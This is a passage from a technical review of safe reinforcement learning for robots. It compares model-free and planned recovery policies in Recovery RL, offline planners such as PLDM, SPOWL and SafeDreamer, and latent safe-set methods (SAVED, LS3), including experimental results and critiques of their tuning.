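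Thananjeyan and colleagues do not mention an ensemble for the image planner. They describe a dynamics network with one output per latent dimension, which suggests it predicts a single next state and no variance. Such a model could not represent the 40% chance that the retreat hits a wall. It would have to predict a hit, a miss or something in between.

The missing ensemble may well matter. The Stanford lecture covers a 2019 project in which a planner learned to handle objects with a five-fingered robot hand. In simulation, the planner needed an ensemble of at least three networks to perform well. Its model received the positions of the hand and the object, which are probably easier to predict than latent states learned from images.

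### What planning gains from the same data

The dynamics model can learn from transitions without a violation, which make up 16,534 of the 20,000 in the image maze. The next image shows how far and in which direction the robot moved, and this knowledge is also useful near walls. The critic trains on these transitions too, but it learns little from those far from any wall, because its target there is close to 0 whatever the robot does.

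The model also needs no violation labels, so it could learn from unannotated recordings of ordinary operation, as long as the robot logged its actions. The critic still needs labels, and planning doesn't reduce the number of violations the critic has to learn from.

The designer can also change the cost without retraining the dynamics model. Suppose the gripper must avoid a fragile instrument on the left side of the table. If the latent state encodes the gripper's position, the designer can add a penalty for entering that area to the planner's sum. A model-free recovery policy would need more training before its actions changed.

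The same flexibility helps during ordinary learning, because the planner uses each new version of the critic immediately, while a model-free policy needs many gradient steps to adjust to it. Thananjeyan and colleagues also suggest using the dynamics model to look one or more steps ahead when deciding whether the recovery policy should take over, much as FARL's alarm does.

Whether these gains justify the added complexity depends on how hard the world is to predict. According to the lecture, model-based learning is far more data-efficient when the model is easy to learn, but a model is sometimes harder to learn than a policy. For example, a policy for backing a gripper away from a stack may be easier to learn than a model of how the blocks will tumble, because the motion is simple.

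### Needing accurate predictions in dangerous states

A planner can exploit errors in the dynamics model as well as errors in the critic. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper will slide past a block, the planner may choose that plan because of the error. The Stanford lecture gives the example of a robot that has learned from its data that going right means going higher. The planner sends it right, over a cliff that the data never covered.

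The lecture's remedy is to execute the plans, add the results to the data and retrain, after which the robot climbs to the top and stops. This has a serious drawback for a recovery system, because the robot has to fall off the cliff to learn about it. Deliberate violations in the offline data let the robot learn about some such hazards in advance, under supervision.

Some errors matter much more than others. Nair and colleagues proved a condition for a planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose any plan within a tolerance τ of the best one is acceptable. The planner is sure to pick an acceptable plan if two things hold:

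- The predicted cost of the best plan is off by less than τ.
- The predicted cost of every unacceptable plan is off by less than its true gap to the best plan, minus τ.

For example, suppose the best recovery plan has a true cost of 0.5 and τ is 0.2. The predicted cost of this plan may be off by up to 0.2. A disastrous plan with a cost of 2 costs 1.5 more than the best plan, so an error of up to 1.3 in its prediction is harmless. For a mediocre plan with a cost of 0.8, the limit is only 0.1. The model's predictions of how badly the blocks will scatter can therefore be rough, but its predictions for plans that narrowly avoid touching the blocks have to be precise.

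Nair and colleagues checked this in a simple navigation task by sampling 100 plans and adding artificial errors to ten at a time. Errors in the ten best plans sharply reduced the success rate, while errors in the ten worst had almost no effect.

This is awkward for recovery, because the offline data contain few examples of good escapes. In the image maze, as on the surgical robot, most logged actions near an obstacle lead into it. The model's predictions may therefore be most accurate for plans that end in a collision, where accuracy matters least. In a maze this may do little harm, since moving away from a wall is much like moving through open space. With blocks, pulling back can drag a neighbouring block along or remove its support, and the model can't learn this from data on pushing forward.

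A low average prediction error is weak evidence that a model is good enough for planning. Nair and colleagues compared several models on 1,000 random action sequences in a block-pushing task. Their goal-aware model, which predicts how the scene differs from a goal image, was no more accurate than the others on average, but it was much more accurate on the ten best sequences. Its success rate was also 10 to 20 percentage points higher in three of four tasks. A recovery planner has no goal image, so it would need another signal for which parts of the scene matter, such as the violation labels.

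The encoder can matter just as much. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* tests planning on Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. With a plain decoder-free model, planning succeeded in 72% of trials when the scene's appearance was fixed, but in only 9% when it varied among 24 appearances. Adding an inverse dynamics model, which learns to infer the action from successive latent states, raised these rates to 88% and 77%. Inferring actions makes the encoder favour information about what the robot can move, rather than colours and backgrounds. A recovery planner needs this information, but it also needs to know about obstacles that the robot should never move.

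## What comparisons from the same data show

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested model-based and model-free recovery policies in six simulated tasks. They started both kinds from the same offline data in each task and repeated every training run with ten random seeds.

### The six tasks

In three of the tasks, the robot is a point that knows its own position and must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, a wall or the boundary. The image maze is a shorter task of the same kind with different walls, and the robot sees it only through colour images. In the other two tasks, which the paper calls Object Extraction, a gripper must lift a red block without toppling any block. One version adds another arm that moves back and forth through the workspace, and touching this arm also counts as a violation.

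| Task | Input | Offline transitions | With a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Position | 8,000 | 455 | Both kinds beat earlier methods |
| Navigation 2 | Position | 8,000 | 778 | Both kinds beat earlier methods |
| Maze | Position | 10,000 | 1,163 | Both kinds beat earlier methods |
| Image maze | Images | 20,000 | 3,466 | Both kinds beat earlier methods |
| Block lifting | Coordinates | 20,000 | 363 | Planned recovery clearly better |
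| Block lifting, moving arm | Coordinates | 20,000 | 896 | Planned recovery clearly better |

The five earlier methods each train a single policy for both the task and safety. Four use a safety critic pretrained on the same data as Recovery RL's, and the fifth subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a violation occurs. They often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL, but with many more violations.

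The score is the ratio of successes to violations, as in the surgical robot experiment. Depending on the task, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the best earlier method. In an earlier version of the paper, with three runs per task, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported a range of 2 to 80 times. The size of Recovery RL's advantage is therefore much less certain than the fact that it has one.

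Very different results can also give the same ratio. A run with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 100/10, or 10, and so does a run with 9 successes and no violations. In block lifting with the moving arm, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best earlier method, so its advantage there came from fewer violations.

Thananjeyan and colleagues do not identify either kind of recovery policy as better in the navigation tasks or the image maze. The evidence for planning comes from block lifting, where model-free recovery did much worse than planned recovery.

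### Block lifting from coordinates

The planner for block lifting was almost certainly PETS. The paper's text presents the image maze as the simulated test of vision-based control, and Thananjeyan and colleagues' project page lists the maze separately from the two manipulation tasks. However, one caption in the paper mentions learning contact-rich tasks from images in simulation, which could suggest that block lifting was one of them.

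Its advantage may not carry over to camera images, where predictions are harder to get right and the planner apparently had no ensemble.

With coordinates as input, the robot learned the sensible strategy of nudging the red block away from its neighbours before grasping it. It had help from 1,000 transitions of task demonstrations, which every method received to pretrain the task policy's critic.

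The robot needed little offline data about violations. Performance remained good when Thananjeyan and colleagues cut the offline dataset from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and dropped substantially only below that. If the smaller dataset had the same share of violations, it contained about 18. According to the earlier version of the paper, this test used planned recovery, so it doesn't show how much data model-free recovery needs. An encoder or an image-based critic would probably need more.

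### Which part failed when a violation happened

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded the share of constraint violations that happened when the recovery policy was already in control. The table gives the average and standard error. It leaves out the first two navigation tasks, where Recovery RL almost never violated a constraint.

| Task | Model-free recovery in control | Planned recovery in control |
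|---|---|---|
| Maze | 82.8% ± 11.5 | 85.8% ± 3.9 |
| Image maze | 71.7% ± 15.6 | 58.3% ± 5.9 |
| Block lifting | 95.4% ± 2.4 | 98.3% ± 1.7 |
| Block lifting, moving arm | 55.0% ± 4.9 | 26.9% ± 5.5 |

If a violation occurred while the recovery policy was inactive, the critic had failed to detect the danger. When the recovery policy was already in control, the critic had detected the danger, but perhaps too late for any action to help. A high share of violations during recovery therefore doesn't prove that the recovery policy chose badly. The share also doesn't measure how many violations occurred, so a method with a 98% share can have far fewer violations than one with a 95% share.

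In ordinary block lifting, the critic had almost always flagged a problem by the time a block toppled, whichever recovery policy the robot used. So the large difference in performance probably arose after the flag, either because the planner chose better actions or because it had more time.

With the moving arm, about 73% of the violations under planned recovery happened while the task policy was in control. That share could be high partly because the planner works well, and not only because the critic misses violations. Suppose model-free recovery led to 100 violations, 55 with the recovery policy in control and 45 that the critic missed. If the critic missed the same 45 under planned recovery, the planner's 26.9% share would be only about 17 violations. The planner would then have prevented most of the violations it had a chance to prevent. The real numbers may differ, since the two variants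 don't have identical critics.

For the image maze, the difference between the two shares is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't evidence that either policy reacted better. The shares also changed a lot between versions of the paper. Using three runs and the same risk settings, Thananjeyan and colleagues originally reported 19.4% for model-free and 16.7% for planned recovery in the image maze, and concluded that the critic was the bottleneck. The final figures suggest that the problem was the recovery policy or late alarms. For the moving arm, the shares fell from 94.3% and 83.3% to the values in the table. Only the pattern in ordinary block lifting stayed much the same, so only that pattern deserves some weight.

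### Whether planning can correct the critic's mistakes

A small example shows how planning could compensate for errors in the critic, as Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect it did in block lifting.

Suppose the gripper is next to a block and the task policy proposes an action that the critic rates as too risky. The recovery policy can move left, which is safe, or right, which will soon topple the block. The critic wrongly rates moving right as less risky (0.05) than moving left (0.10). A model-free policy that minimizes the critic's output moves right.

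A planner also evaluates the states that follow:

| Plan | Critic's output now | One step later | Two steps later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Right, with a correct prediction | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Right, with the block wrongly predicted to stay upright | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

If the dynamics model correctly predicts that the block will tilt, the critic rates the predicted states as dangerous. Moving right then scores 1.40, so the planner moves left. If the model wrongly predicts that the block will stay upright, moving right scores only 0.16, so the planner makes the same mistake as the model-free policy.

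The correction works because the critic's risk estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. With a discount factor γ of 0.85, a risk of 0.55 at the next step implies a risk of about 0.47 now, not the critic's estimate of 0.05. Training with the Bellman equation should have removed this inconsistency, but it may not have done so yet, especially with only 363 violations to learn from. The planner in effect repeats part of the Bellman calculation at run time, using predicted states instead of logged ones.

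This also limits what planning can correct. Planning doesn't help if the critic underestimates the risk of the tilting block too. It also doesn't help if the task policy itself proposes moving right, because the critic's output of 0.05 would leave the recovery policy inactive.

The most serious difficulty is that the critic and the dynamics model learn from the same transitions. The critic is likely to be wrong about actions the data don't cover, and the model may be too. Planning should help most where predictions of motion generalize more easily than predictions of risk. For example, a model trained on movements in one part of the workspace may predict where the gripper will end up in another part, but the critic still needs labels to learn what is dangerous there.

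A direct test of this explanation would give both recovery policies the same fixed critic and vary the planner's horizon. With a horizon of zero, the planner only searches for the action with the lowest current risk. If it still beat the model-free policy, the benefit would come from the search rather than from predicting future states.

### Other differences between the two variants

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and the risk threshold for each kind of recovery policy. In ordinary block lifting, they used a γ of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25 for model-free recovery, but 0.85 and 0.35 for model-based recovery. The table gives the violation probability above which each policy takes over, calculated as for the image maze.

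| Steps before the violation | Model-free recovery takes over above | Planned recovery takes over above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 41% |
| 2 | 44% | 48% |
| 3 | 59% | 57% |
| 4 | 79% | 67% |
| 5 | never | 79% |
| 6 | never | 93% |

The settings let the planner take control up to six steps before a near-certain violation, compared with at most four for the model-free policy. The two extra steps could be enough to back the gripper away from a block before touching it. But the planner's alarm is slightly less sensitive to dangers one or two steps away, so the settings don't favour planning in every situation.

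With the moving arm, both variants use a γ of 0.85, but the threshold is 0.35 for model-free recovery and 0.25 for planned recovery. The planner again gets two extra steps, eight instead of six. In the three navigation tasks that use positions, the two variants have identical settings, and in the image maze both get at most five steps. Planning was clearly better only in the two tasks where it also had earlier warning. Those are also the only tasks that involve handling objects, so either the earlier warning or the object handling could explain the result.

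Separate tuning is reasonable if the aim is to compare each method at its best. A model-free policy might do worse with a γ of 0.85, which blurs the difference between safe and dangerous actions. But with separate tuning, the results can't show how much of the advantage comes from planning.

A sensitivity test makes it somewhat less likely that the threshold alone explains planned recovery's advantage. The researchers tried three values of γ in ordinary block lifting, and for a given γ, planned recovery kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds. They didn't report the same test for model-free recovery, which would be needed to see whether earlier warning closes the gap.

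The variants differ in other ways too. More frequent updates should favour model-free recovery, while the ensemble and the extra computation per action should favour planning. Both variants start from the same transitions, but their critics soon train on different data because the critic learns from the robot's own behaviour.

For lifting blocks from camera images, the paper contains no comparison at all.

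### Planning from limited navigation data

The later paper *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the offline data much more systematically. It tested one planner and five model-free methods on 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments. The robot is again a point that has to reach a goal, and it sees the scene from above in 64-by-64-pixel images. The data contain no rewards or violation labels.

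The planner, PLDM, learns to predict latent states without reconstructing images. It then searches for actions that bring the predicted latent states close to the latent state of the goal. The model-free methods learn policies from the same recordings. One of them, HILP, first learns a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. It then learns a policy that can move in any chosen direction through this space.

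In one environment, a wall with a single door separates two rooms, and the goal is always in the other room. The table gives the success rates with 3 million transitions, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Good data | Data in which the robot never passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (PLDM) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| Four other model-free methods | 86.0–96.4% | 8.4–26.3% |

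Planning was the worst of the six methods when good data was plentiful. Sobal and colleagues suspect this is because the planner learns only how the world responds to actions, so it gains little from seeing good routes. When no recording showed the robot crossing between the rooms, planning beat four of the model-free methods, but HILP still succeeded every time. Since HILP doesn't plan, a well-organized latent space can matter more than the ability to predict.

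With only a few thousand transitions, planning succeeded in almost half of the trials, more than any model-free method. HILP needed more data than the others. However, the tuning was again uneven. Sobal and colleagues adjusted the planner's training settings for each dataset size but kept the model-free methods' settings the same in this environment.

The result for new layouts is more convincing because the model-free methods were tuned for each dataset there too. All six methods were trained on mazes with 5 to 40 different layouts and tested on layouts not in the data. PLDM generalized well even from five layouts, whereas the model-free methods failed. Every method succeeded in at least 97% of trials when the maze stayed the same, so the difficulty was specific to new layouts. This is probably the strongest argument for planning when a robot has to recover in a rearranged scene.

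In one test similar to recovery, the robot had to keep away from another point that chased it for 100 steps. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of PLDM's planning cost, so that the planner chose actions leading away from the pursuer, and reversed the direction that HILP's policy followed. Neither method received further training. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance. The other four methods could not be tested this way because their policies can only move towards a goal.

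Data for recovery are also often scarce, which would favour planning. But a prediction error that only briefly stops the robot at a wall in the two-room environment may make it topple a stack of blocks in another task.

Planning with PLDM was also about 100 times slower than one of the model-free methods in the two-room environment. A 200-step episode took 13.4 seconds compared with 0.12, or about 67 milliseconds per action compared with 0.6. That delay may be acceptable for a slow gripper but could matter when a block is already tipping.

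### Planning and policies in online training

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) compares planning and learned policies without offline data. Its simulated robots learn online from sensors that measure their own bodies and the distances to nearby objects, not from images. The paper's method, SPOWL, trains a policy and a world model together. At each step, a planner looks three steps ahead, and the robot executes either the planned action or the policy's action.

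Latyshev and colleagues also ran SPOWL with the planner alone and with the policy alone. Planning reduced violations when the robot had to push an object, because the planner could predict that a badly placed object would cause trouble later. With a four-legged robot, which is difficult to control, the policy learned faster and the planner caught up only near the end of training. In a simple driving task, planning earned more reward early on, but the robot was slow to learn about danger because unsafe transitions were rare.

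The advantage in pushing fits the block-lifting results from Recovery RL, and both variants in this comparison use the same architecture. But each variant collects its own experience, so they don't learn from the same data.

The comparison also includes SafeDreamer, an existing method that uses a world model for both planning and policy training. It considers only plans whose predicted cost stays below a fixed limit. The table gives the reward per episode after 5 million steps, with the cost of violations in brackets. The last column covers three model-free methods designed to keep the cost below 25.

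| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | Model-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car to a goal | 31.3 (1.0) | 6.6 (0) | 18.4–21.6 (25.6–34.8) |
| Push an object | 18.7 (1.8) | 12.5 (7.3) | 2.4–10.4 (24.2–25.8) |
| Walk to a goal, dog-like robot | 19.0 (0.3) | 1.1 (0) | 0 (0–21.8) |
| Walk to a goal, ant-like robot | 38.9 (2.0) | 0.2 (0) | 0–5.1 (0–41.5) |

The model-free methods earned no reward with the dog-like robot and at most 5.1 with the ant-like one. These results hardly support Latyshev and colleagues' claim that the model-free methods successfully learned the two walking tasks while SafeDreamer stagnated. SafeDreamer could not start collecting data with the ant-like robot because it requires episodes longer than 16 steps, and that robot's episodes can end sooner. This is a limitation of the software more than evidence against planning.

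The car task is a better example of model-free learning beating SafeDreamer, but the higher reward came with far more violations. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered the cost limit of one model-free method from 25 to 2, its reward in this task fell to 3.5, below SafeDreamer's, and its cost was still 7.5.

Other tests examined how to score a plan. When the planner added up only the violations predicted over the next three steps, it could detect danger too late and needed an extremely low limit on predicted violations to stay safe. Adding a critic's estimate of later violations improved long-term predictions, but early in training this estimate was so high that a fixed limit ruled out most exploration. SPOWL therefore sets the limit to the average predicted violations of the policy's own proposals, so the limit changes as the policy learns.

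SPOWL executes a planned action only if its critics rate it at least as rewarding and at least as safe as the policy's action. In the tests, the robot used the planned action more than 60% of the time, and combining planning with the policy generally worked better than using either alone. The check protects the robot from some errors in the dynamics model, but it also means that the critics' estimates decide which action is used. In the example with the block, SPOWL would reject the planner's move to the left, with a risk of 0.10, in favour of the policy's move to the right, with a risk of 0.05. SPOWL averages five cost critics to make such errors less likely, but this doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake.

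## Latent safe sets: planning back to where the task is known to work

Methods that learn from successes rather than failures let a robot explore as long as it can return to a state from which it has already completed the task. Such a state is probably safe, because completing the task means avoiding a violation. In block lifting, for example, the gripper could try a new route to the red block if it could still reach, within a few steps, a position from which it has lifted the block before.

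This approach needs no separate recovery policy. A single planner pursues the task, and every plan has to include the way back.

### The guarantee when the dynamics are known

The idea comes from control theory. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, consider a machine that repeats a task from the same starting state. They assume that the controller knows the dynamics exactly and that nothing is random. The controller also needs one successful attempt to start from, but this can be a poor one, such as a race car's very slow first lap.

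The controller stores every state from every successful attempt. This collection is the sampled safe set. For each stored state, the controller also keeps the lowest cost at which an earlier attempt got from there to the goal. At each time step, it searches for the N-step plan that minimizes

cost of the N steps + stored cost from the final state

No state in the plan may violate a constraint, and the final state must be in the safe set. As in other forms of MPC, the controller replans after every action.

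Once the controller has found one such plan, it will always find another. Say the current plan ends in a stored state A. After the first action, the machine is exactly where the model predicted, so the other N − 1 actions still lead to A. In an earlier attempt, a recorded action took the machine from A to another stored state B. The controller can add that action to the end of the remaining plan to get a new N-step plan that ends in the safe set. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility.

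By the same argument, performance never gets worse from one attempt to the next. The extended plan has the same cost as what was left of the old one, and the controller switches to a different plan only if that plan's cost is no higher. In a simulation where a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target, the first attempt took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16.

The argument fails if the machine ends up even slightly off the predicted state, because the old plan may then miss A. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) notes that the standard proof doesn't apply to uncertain systems. For linear systems, Rosolia and Borrelli solved the problem in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) by adding all the points between the stored states to the safe set. In a linear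 system, a mixture of two safe paths is also a safe path, but not if the paths pass on either side of an obstacle, since a point halfway between them may be inside it.

Thananjeyan extends the guarantees to nonlinear systems with random disturbances, but the controller still requires the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances, which are usually unknown for a robot that pushes blocks.

### SAVED: learned dynamics and a distance test

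In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) gave up the guarantees and let the robot learn its dynamics. SAVED plans with an ensemble of five dynamics networks, as PETS does, and uses five more networks to estimate the remaining cost at the end of a plan. The first safe set comes from demonstrations. The robot receives coordinates rather than images, and the user provides a function that checks whether a state violates a constraint.

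A predicted state will almost never match a stored one exactly, so SAVED uses a simple density estimate that treats every state within a distance α of a stored state as safe. The planner predicts several paths for each candidate plan and discards the plan if any path ends outside this safe set or if too many paths violate a constraint.

In a navigation task, a small α left the robot barely able to explore, and it struggled to find the goal. A large α let it enter unsafe states early in training.

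SAVED's most impressive result is on a knot-tying task with the da Vinci surgical robot. The robot had to improve on 100 hand-programmed demonstrations while staying within a 1 cm tube around them. It learned only the step in which one arm wraps the thread around the other. Over 50 attempts, which took about an hour, it succeeded more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the other methods. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials and needed about 22 steps on average, down from 34 in the demonstrations. Each experiment consisted of only three runs, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

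In a second task, the same robot had to trace a figure 8, but it found a shortcut where the path crosses itself. This exposed a limitation of safe sets, which record that the goal is reachable from a state but not which parts of the task the robot has completed. The researchers had to split the figure into two separate tasks.

### Why a distance test doesn't work for images

Each state in SAVED's tasks had fewer than 17 numbers, whereas a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. The distance between two images is also a poor measure of how far apart the situations are. Many pixels can change when the robot's arm moves slightly to one side, even though the situation is just as safe, while few change when a block tilts by a few degrees and may be about to fall. Thananjeyan gives this as the main obstacle to using SAVED with images, because the method assumes a natural measure of how far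 apart two states are for the robot.

The distance test also becomes slow when there are many stored states. The sequential pushing task described below starts with 500 successful demonstrations of 150 steps each, or 75,000 states. Its planner checks about 100,000 predicted end states before each action. Comparing every end state with every stored state would take 7.5 billion distance calculations.

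Compressing the images first would reduce the computation per comparison but not the number of comparisons. Distances between latent states also may not be meaningful, since an autoencoder arranges images mainly by the information needed to reconstruct them.

### The networks in LS3

*LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the distance test with a classifier. A variational autoencoder first learns to compress each image into 32 numbers, and the other networks work with this latent state.

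| Network | Output | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | The next latent state, given an action | Logged transitions |
| Safe-set classifier | How confident the robot can be of completing the task from this state | Successful attempts, compared with all other data |
| Constraint classifier | The probability that this state is a violation | Logged violations, compared with other states |
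| Goal classifier | Whether this state is a goal state | Final states of successful attempts, compared with other states |
| Value function | The expected future reward, which depends on how quickly the robot reaches the goal | In simulation, demonstrations and the robot's own attempts |

The dynamics ensemble gives LS3 some information about epistemic uncertainty in latent space, which the image planner in Recovery RL apparently lacked. But the encoder learns only from the offline data, while the other networks keep learning during exploration. If a new situation looks unlike anything in the offline images, the encoder may keep representing it badly.

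Unlike a safety critic, the constraint classifier detects only whether a state is already a violation, not whether one will follow. A block that has begun to tip gets a low score until it has fallen. The planner can predict the fall if it happens within the planning horizon, but only the safe-set classifier can rule out a plan that leads to a later fall.

### Training the safe-set classifier

Labeling states from successful attempts 1 and all others 0 would train the safe-set classifier to reject good states from early in failed attempts. For example, if the robot pushes two blocks correctly and then knocks the third off the table, all the states before that mistake would be labeled 0.

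LS3 uses a recursive target instead:

target = max(1_S, γ_S · f(next state))

Here 1_S is 1 if the state belongs to a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, f is the classifier's current output, and γ_S is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state from a failed attempt can still get a high target if the robot moved from it to a state the classifier scores highly. The equation resembles the one for the safety critic, except that it spreads success rather than failure backwards through the data.

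In sequential pushing, γ_S is 0.9, so a state one step before a clearly safe state gets a target of 0.9, and the two states before that get 0.81 and 0.73. The planner initially accepts states with an output of at least 0.8, so the recursion extends the safe set by about two steps. In the reaching task, γ_S is 0.3 and the initial threshold is 0.5, so even a state one step away has a target below the threshold.

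The recursion makes the output harder to interpret. Consider a state from which a share p of the logged attempts succeeded, and assume that the next state looks about equally safe whether or not the attempt later fails. The average target then satisfies

f = p + (1 − p) · γ_S · f, which gives f = p / (1 − (1 − p) · γ_S)

With γ_S at 0.9, a state from which only 30% of attempts succeeded gets an output of 0.81, so the planner would count it as safe. That is reasonable if the failures came from bad decisions the robot made later and can now avoid, but misleading if the state itself is precarious, for example because the gripper has a weak hold that the camera can't see.

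The policy changes during training, so the robot may forget how to finish from a state it used to handle. SAVED therefore removes very old states from the safe set, while LS3's definition keeps all successes, starting with the demonstrations. *V-MORALS*, a related method, uses images to learn which latent states lead to which long-run outcomes under a given controller. It was tested on three standard control problems, including a pendulum and a simulated humanoid. The resulting map describes only that controller, so the robot would need a new map whenever the controller changes.

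### Choosing an action

To choose an action in sequential pushing, LS3 goes through these steps:

1. The encoder compresses the current image into a latent state.
2. The planner draws 1,000 candidate plans of three actions each and predicts each plan 20 times with the dynamics ensemble.
3. It gives a large penalty to plans with more than a 20% chance of a violation at any step, and to plans that don't end in the latent safe set.
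4. It ranks the plans by predicted reward, including the value of the final state, and refines them over five rounds of the cross-entropy method, with 100 elites per round.
5. The robot executes the first action and replans.

The robot doesn't have to carry out the planned return to the safe set. After each action it can plan again and go somewhat further, as long as the new plan also ends in the safe set. If the attempt succeeds, the safe set grows to include its states. The networks train on the new data after every ten attempts, or every five on the real robot.

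Each action takes 1,000 × 20 × 5 × 3 = 300,000 predictions. This is 15 times as many as in Recovery RL's image maze, and LS3 makes them at every step rather than only during a recovery. The settings for the cable task described below require a million. Training a fast policy to imitate the planner can reduce this computation. Thananjeyan did this with PETS as the planner, and the policy needed considerably less computation at run time while learning from about as little data. With LS3, however, such a policy would no longer check whether each action leaves a way back.

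### When no plan leads back to the safe set

In learning MPC, recursive feasibility guarantees that a suitable plan exists, but LS3 lacks this guarantee because its dynamics model and safe set are both learned approximations. When no candidate plan ends in the safe set, the planner multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again, repeating until at least one plan qualifies.

If the best available plan scores 0.3, for example, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33 and finally 0.26. The classifier's output should never be exactly zero, so some plan will always qualify eventually.

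This weakens the safety claim considerably, because the requirement that every plan lead back to a safe state becomes a preference for plans that end in states that look relatively safe. LS3 also relaxes the condition when the robot most needs it, in unfamiliar states with no known way back. There, Recovery RL would ideally switch to its recovery policy, whereas LS3 continues with the task under the looser condition.

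The rule still helps because the threshold falls in small steps and so stops soon after the first plan qualifies, which excludes plans that score much worse than the best one found. The robot will then tend to move towards more familiar states, much as it would under a recovery policy. Stopping the robot and asking for help would be safer but would interrupt learning. Wilcox and colleagues do not report how often the planner lowered its threshold, so it is hard to tell how often the original condition held.

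### Results in simulation

Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks and one real-world task. All four have a nearly fixed starting state and a fixed goal, and the reward depends only on whether the robot has reached the goal.

| Task | Steps per attempt | Successful demonstrations | Other offline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: move a point around an obstacle | 100 | 50 | 50 attempts with violations |
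| Reaching: move a two-joint arm around a forbidden zone | 100 | 50 | 50 attempts with violations, 100 short random ones |
| Sequential pushing: push three blocks without losing any off the table | 150 | 500 | 300 random or violating attempts |
| Cable routing on a real robot | 50 | 420 | 150 partly random attempts |

The comparison methods include soft actor-critic, which first imitates the demonstrations and receives a penalty for violations, and the same algorithm with Recovery RL added. Another is LS3 without the safe-set condition. The table gives the success rate over all training attempts, with the violation rate in brackets, averaged over ten random seeds.

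| Task | Soft actor-critic | With Recovery RL | LS3 without the safe set | LS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 36.3% (0.6%) | 18.4% (0.1%) | 81.8% (1.9%) | 98.8% (0.5%) |
| Reaching | 50.2% (14.6%) | 47.3% (14.2%) | 73.6% (24.7%) | 87.0% (10.2%) |
| Sequential pushing | 42.5% (3.3%) | 46.6% (5.4%) | 36.6% (12.2%) | 64.8% (10.7%) |

LS3 had the highest success rate in every task, averaged over all of training. This average favors methods that learn quickly, and both versions of soft actor-critic eventually earned similar rewards.

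The comparison with and without the safe set is the clearest test of the main idea, because everything else stays the same. The safe set raised the success rate in all three tasks and cut violations by more than half in navigation and reaching. In sequential pushing, violations fell from 12.2% to 10.7%, which is well within the margin of error, so there is little evidence that the safe set prevented blocks from falling.

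In pushing, LS3 also had about twice as many violations as the agent with Recovery RL. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the other agents' lower success rates, since a robot that makes little progress toward its goal spends less time near danger. This explanation is plausible for navigation, where the agent with Recovery RL succeeded in fewer than one in five attempts.

It is less convincing for pushing. The agent with Recovery RL had 0.116 violations per success, compared with 0.165 for LS3, so its lower success rate doesn't account for the whole difference. Plain soft actor-critic did better still, with 0.078. These ratios are uncertain, and the gap between LS3 and the Recovery RL agent is not much larger than the likely error. But if avoiding fallen blocks is important, these results don't support choosing LS3 for this task. In reaching, LS3 was clearly better, with 0.117 violations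 per success compared with 0.300.

### How much Recovery RL could do in this comparison

Wilcox and colleagues do not say whether the Recovery RL agent used model-free or planned recovery. Model-free recovery seems more likely, because they describe a learned recovery policy and list only its discount factor γ and risk threshold, with no planner settings. In either case, soft actor-critic chose the ordinary actions, while LS3 planned every action. The difference in success rates may have more to do with how each robot learned the task than with how it avoided danger.

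The settings for Recovery RL raise a more serious problem. The table applies the same calculation as for the image maze.

| Task | γ | Risk threshold | Earliest takeover before a certain violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4 steps |
| Sequential pushing | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 step |
| Reaching | 0.55 | 0.7 | Never |
| Cable routing | 0.55 | 0.7 | Never |

In reaching and cable routing, even a violation that is certain to occur at the next step has a value of only 0.55, which is below the threshold, so an accurate critic would never have activated the recovery policy in time. The software may assign each violation label to the action that caused it rather than to the resulting state, which would add one step of warning in every row. A critic that overestimates risk would also react earlier. Even so, the warning is short compared with that under the settings Thananjeyan and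 colleagues chose for Recovery RL, where the risk threshold was at most 0.35 in the image and block-lifting tasks.

The results fit this explanation. Adding Recovery RL lowered the violation rate in reaching only from 14.6% to 14.2%, and raised it in pushing. Violations fell noticeably only in navigation, where the recovery policy had the most warning, but the success rate there also fell by half.

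Wilcox and colleagues tried three or four settings in each simulated task and reported the best one, so they did not simply pick a bad setting. A more cautious threshold may have stopped the robot from learning the task at all. But the comparison is weak evidence about how a safe set performs against a recovery policy that intervenes early enough.

### Routing a cable on a real robot

In the physical experiment, the da Vinci robot grips one end of a red cable and has to bring it to a green target without the cable or the gripper touching a blue obstacle. Collisions are difficult to predict because the rest of the cable bends and drags behind the gripper, and may sweep into the obstacle even when the gripper clears it.

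The demonstrations took a wide detour around the obstacle, which was safe but slow. To collect the random data, the robot followed a demonstration for a while and then took random actions. To train the encoder, Wilcox and colleagues shifted and distorted the recorded images until they had more than 100,000.

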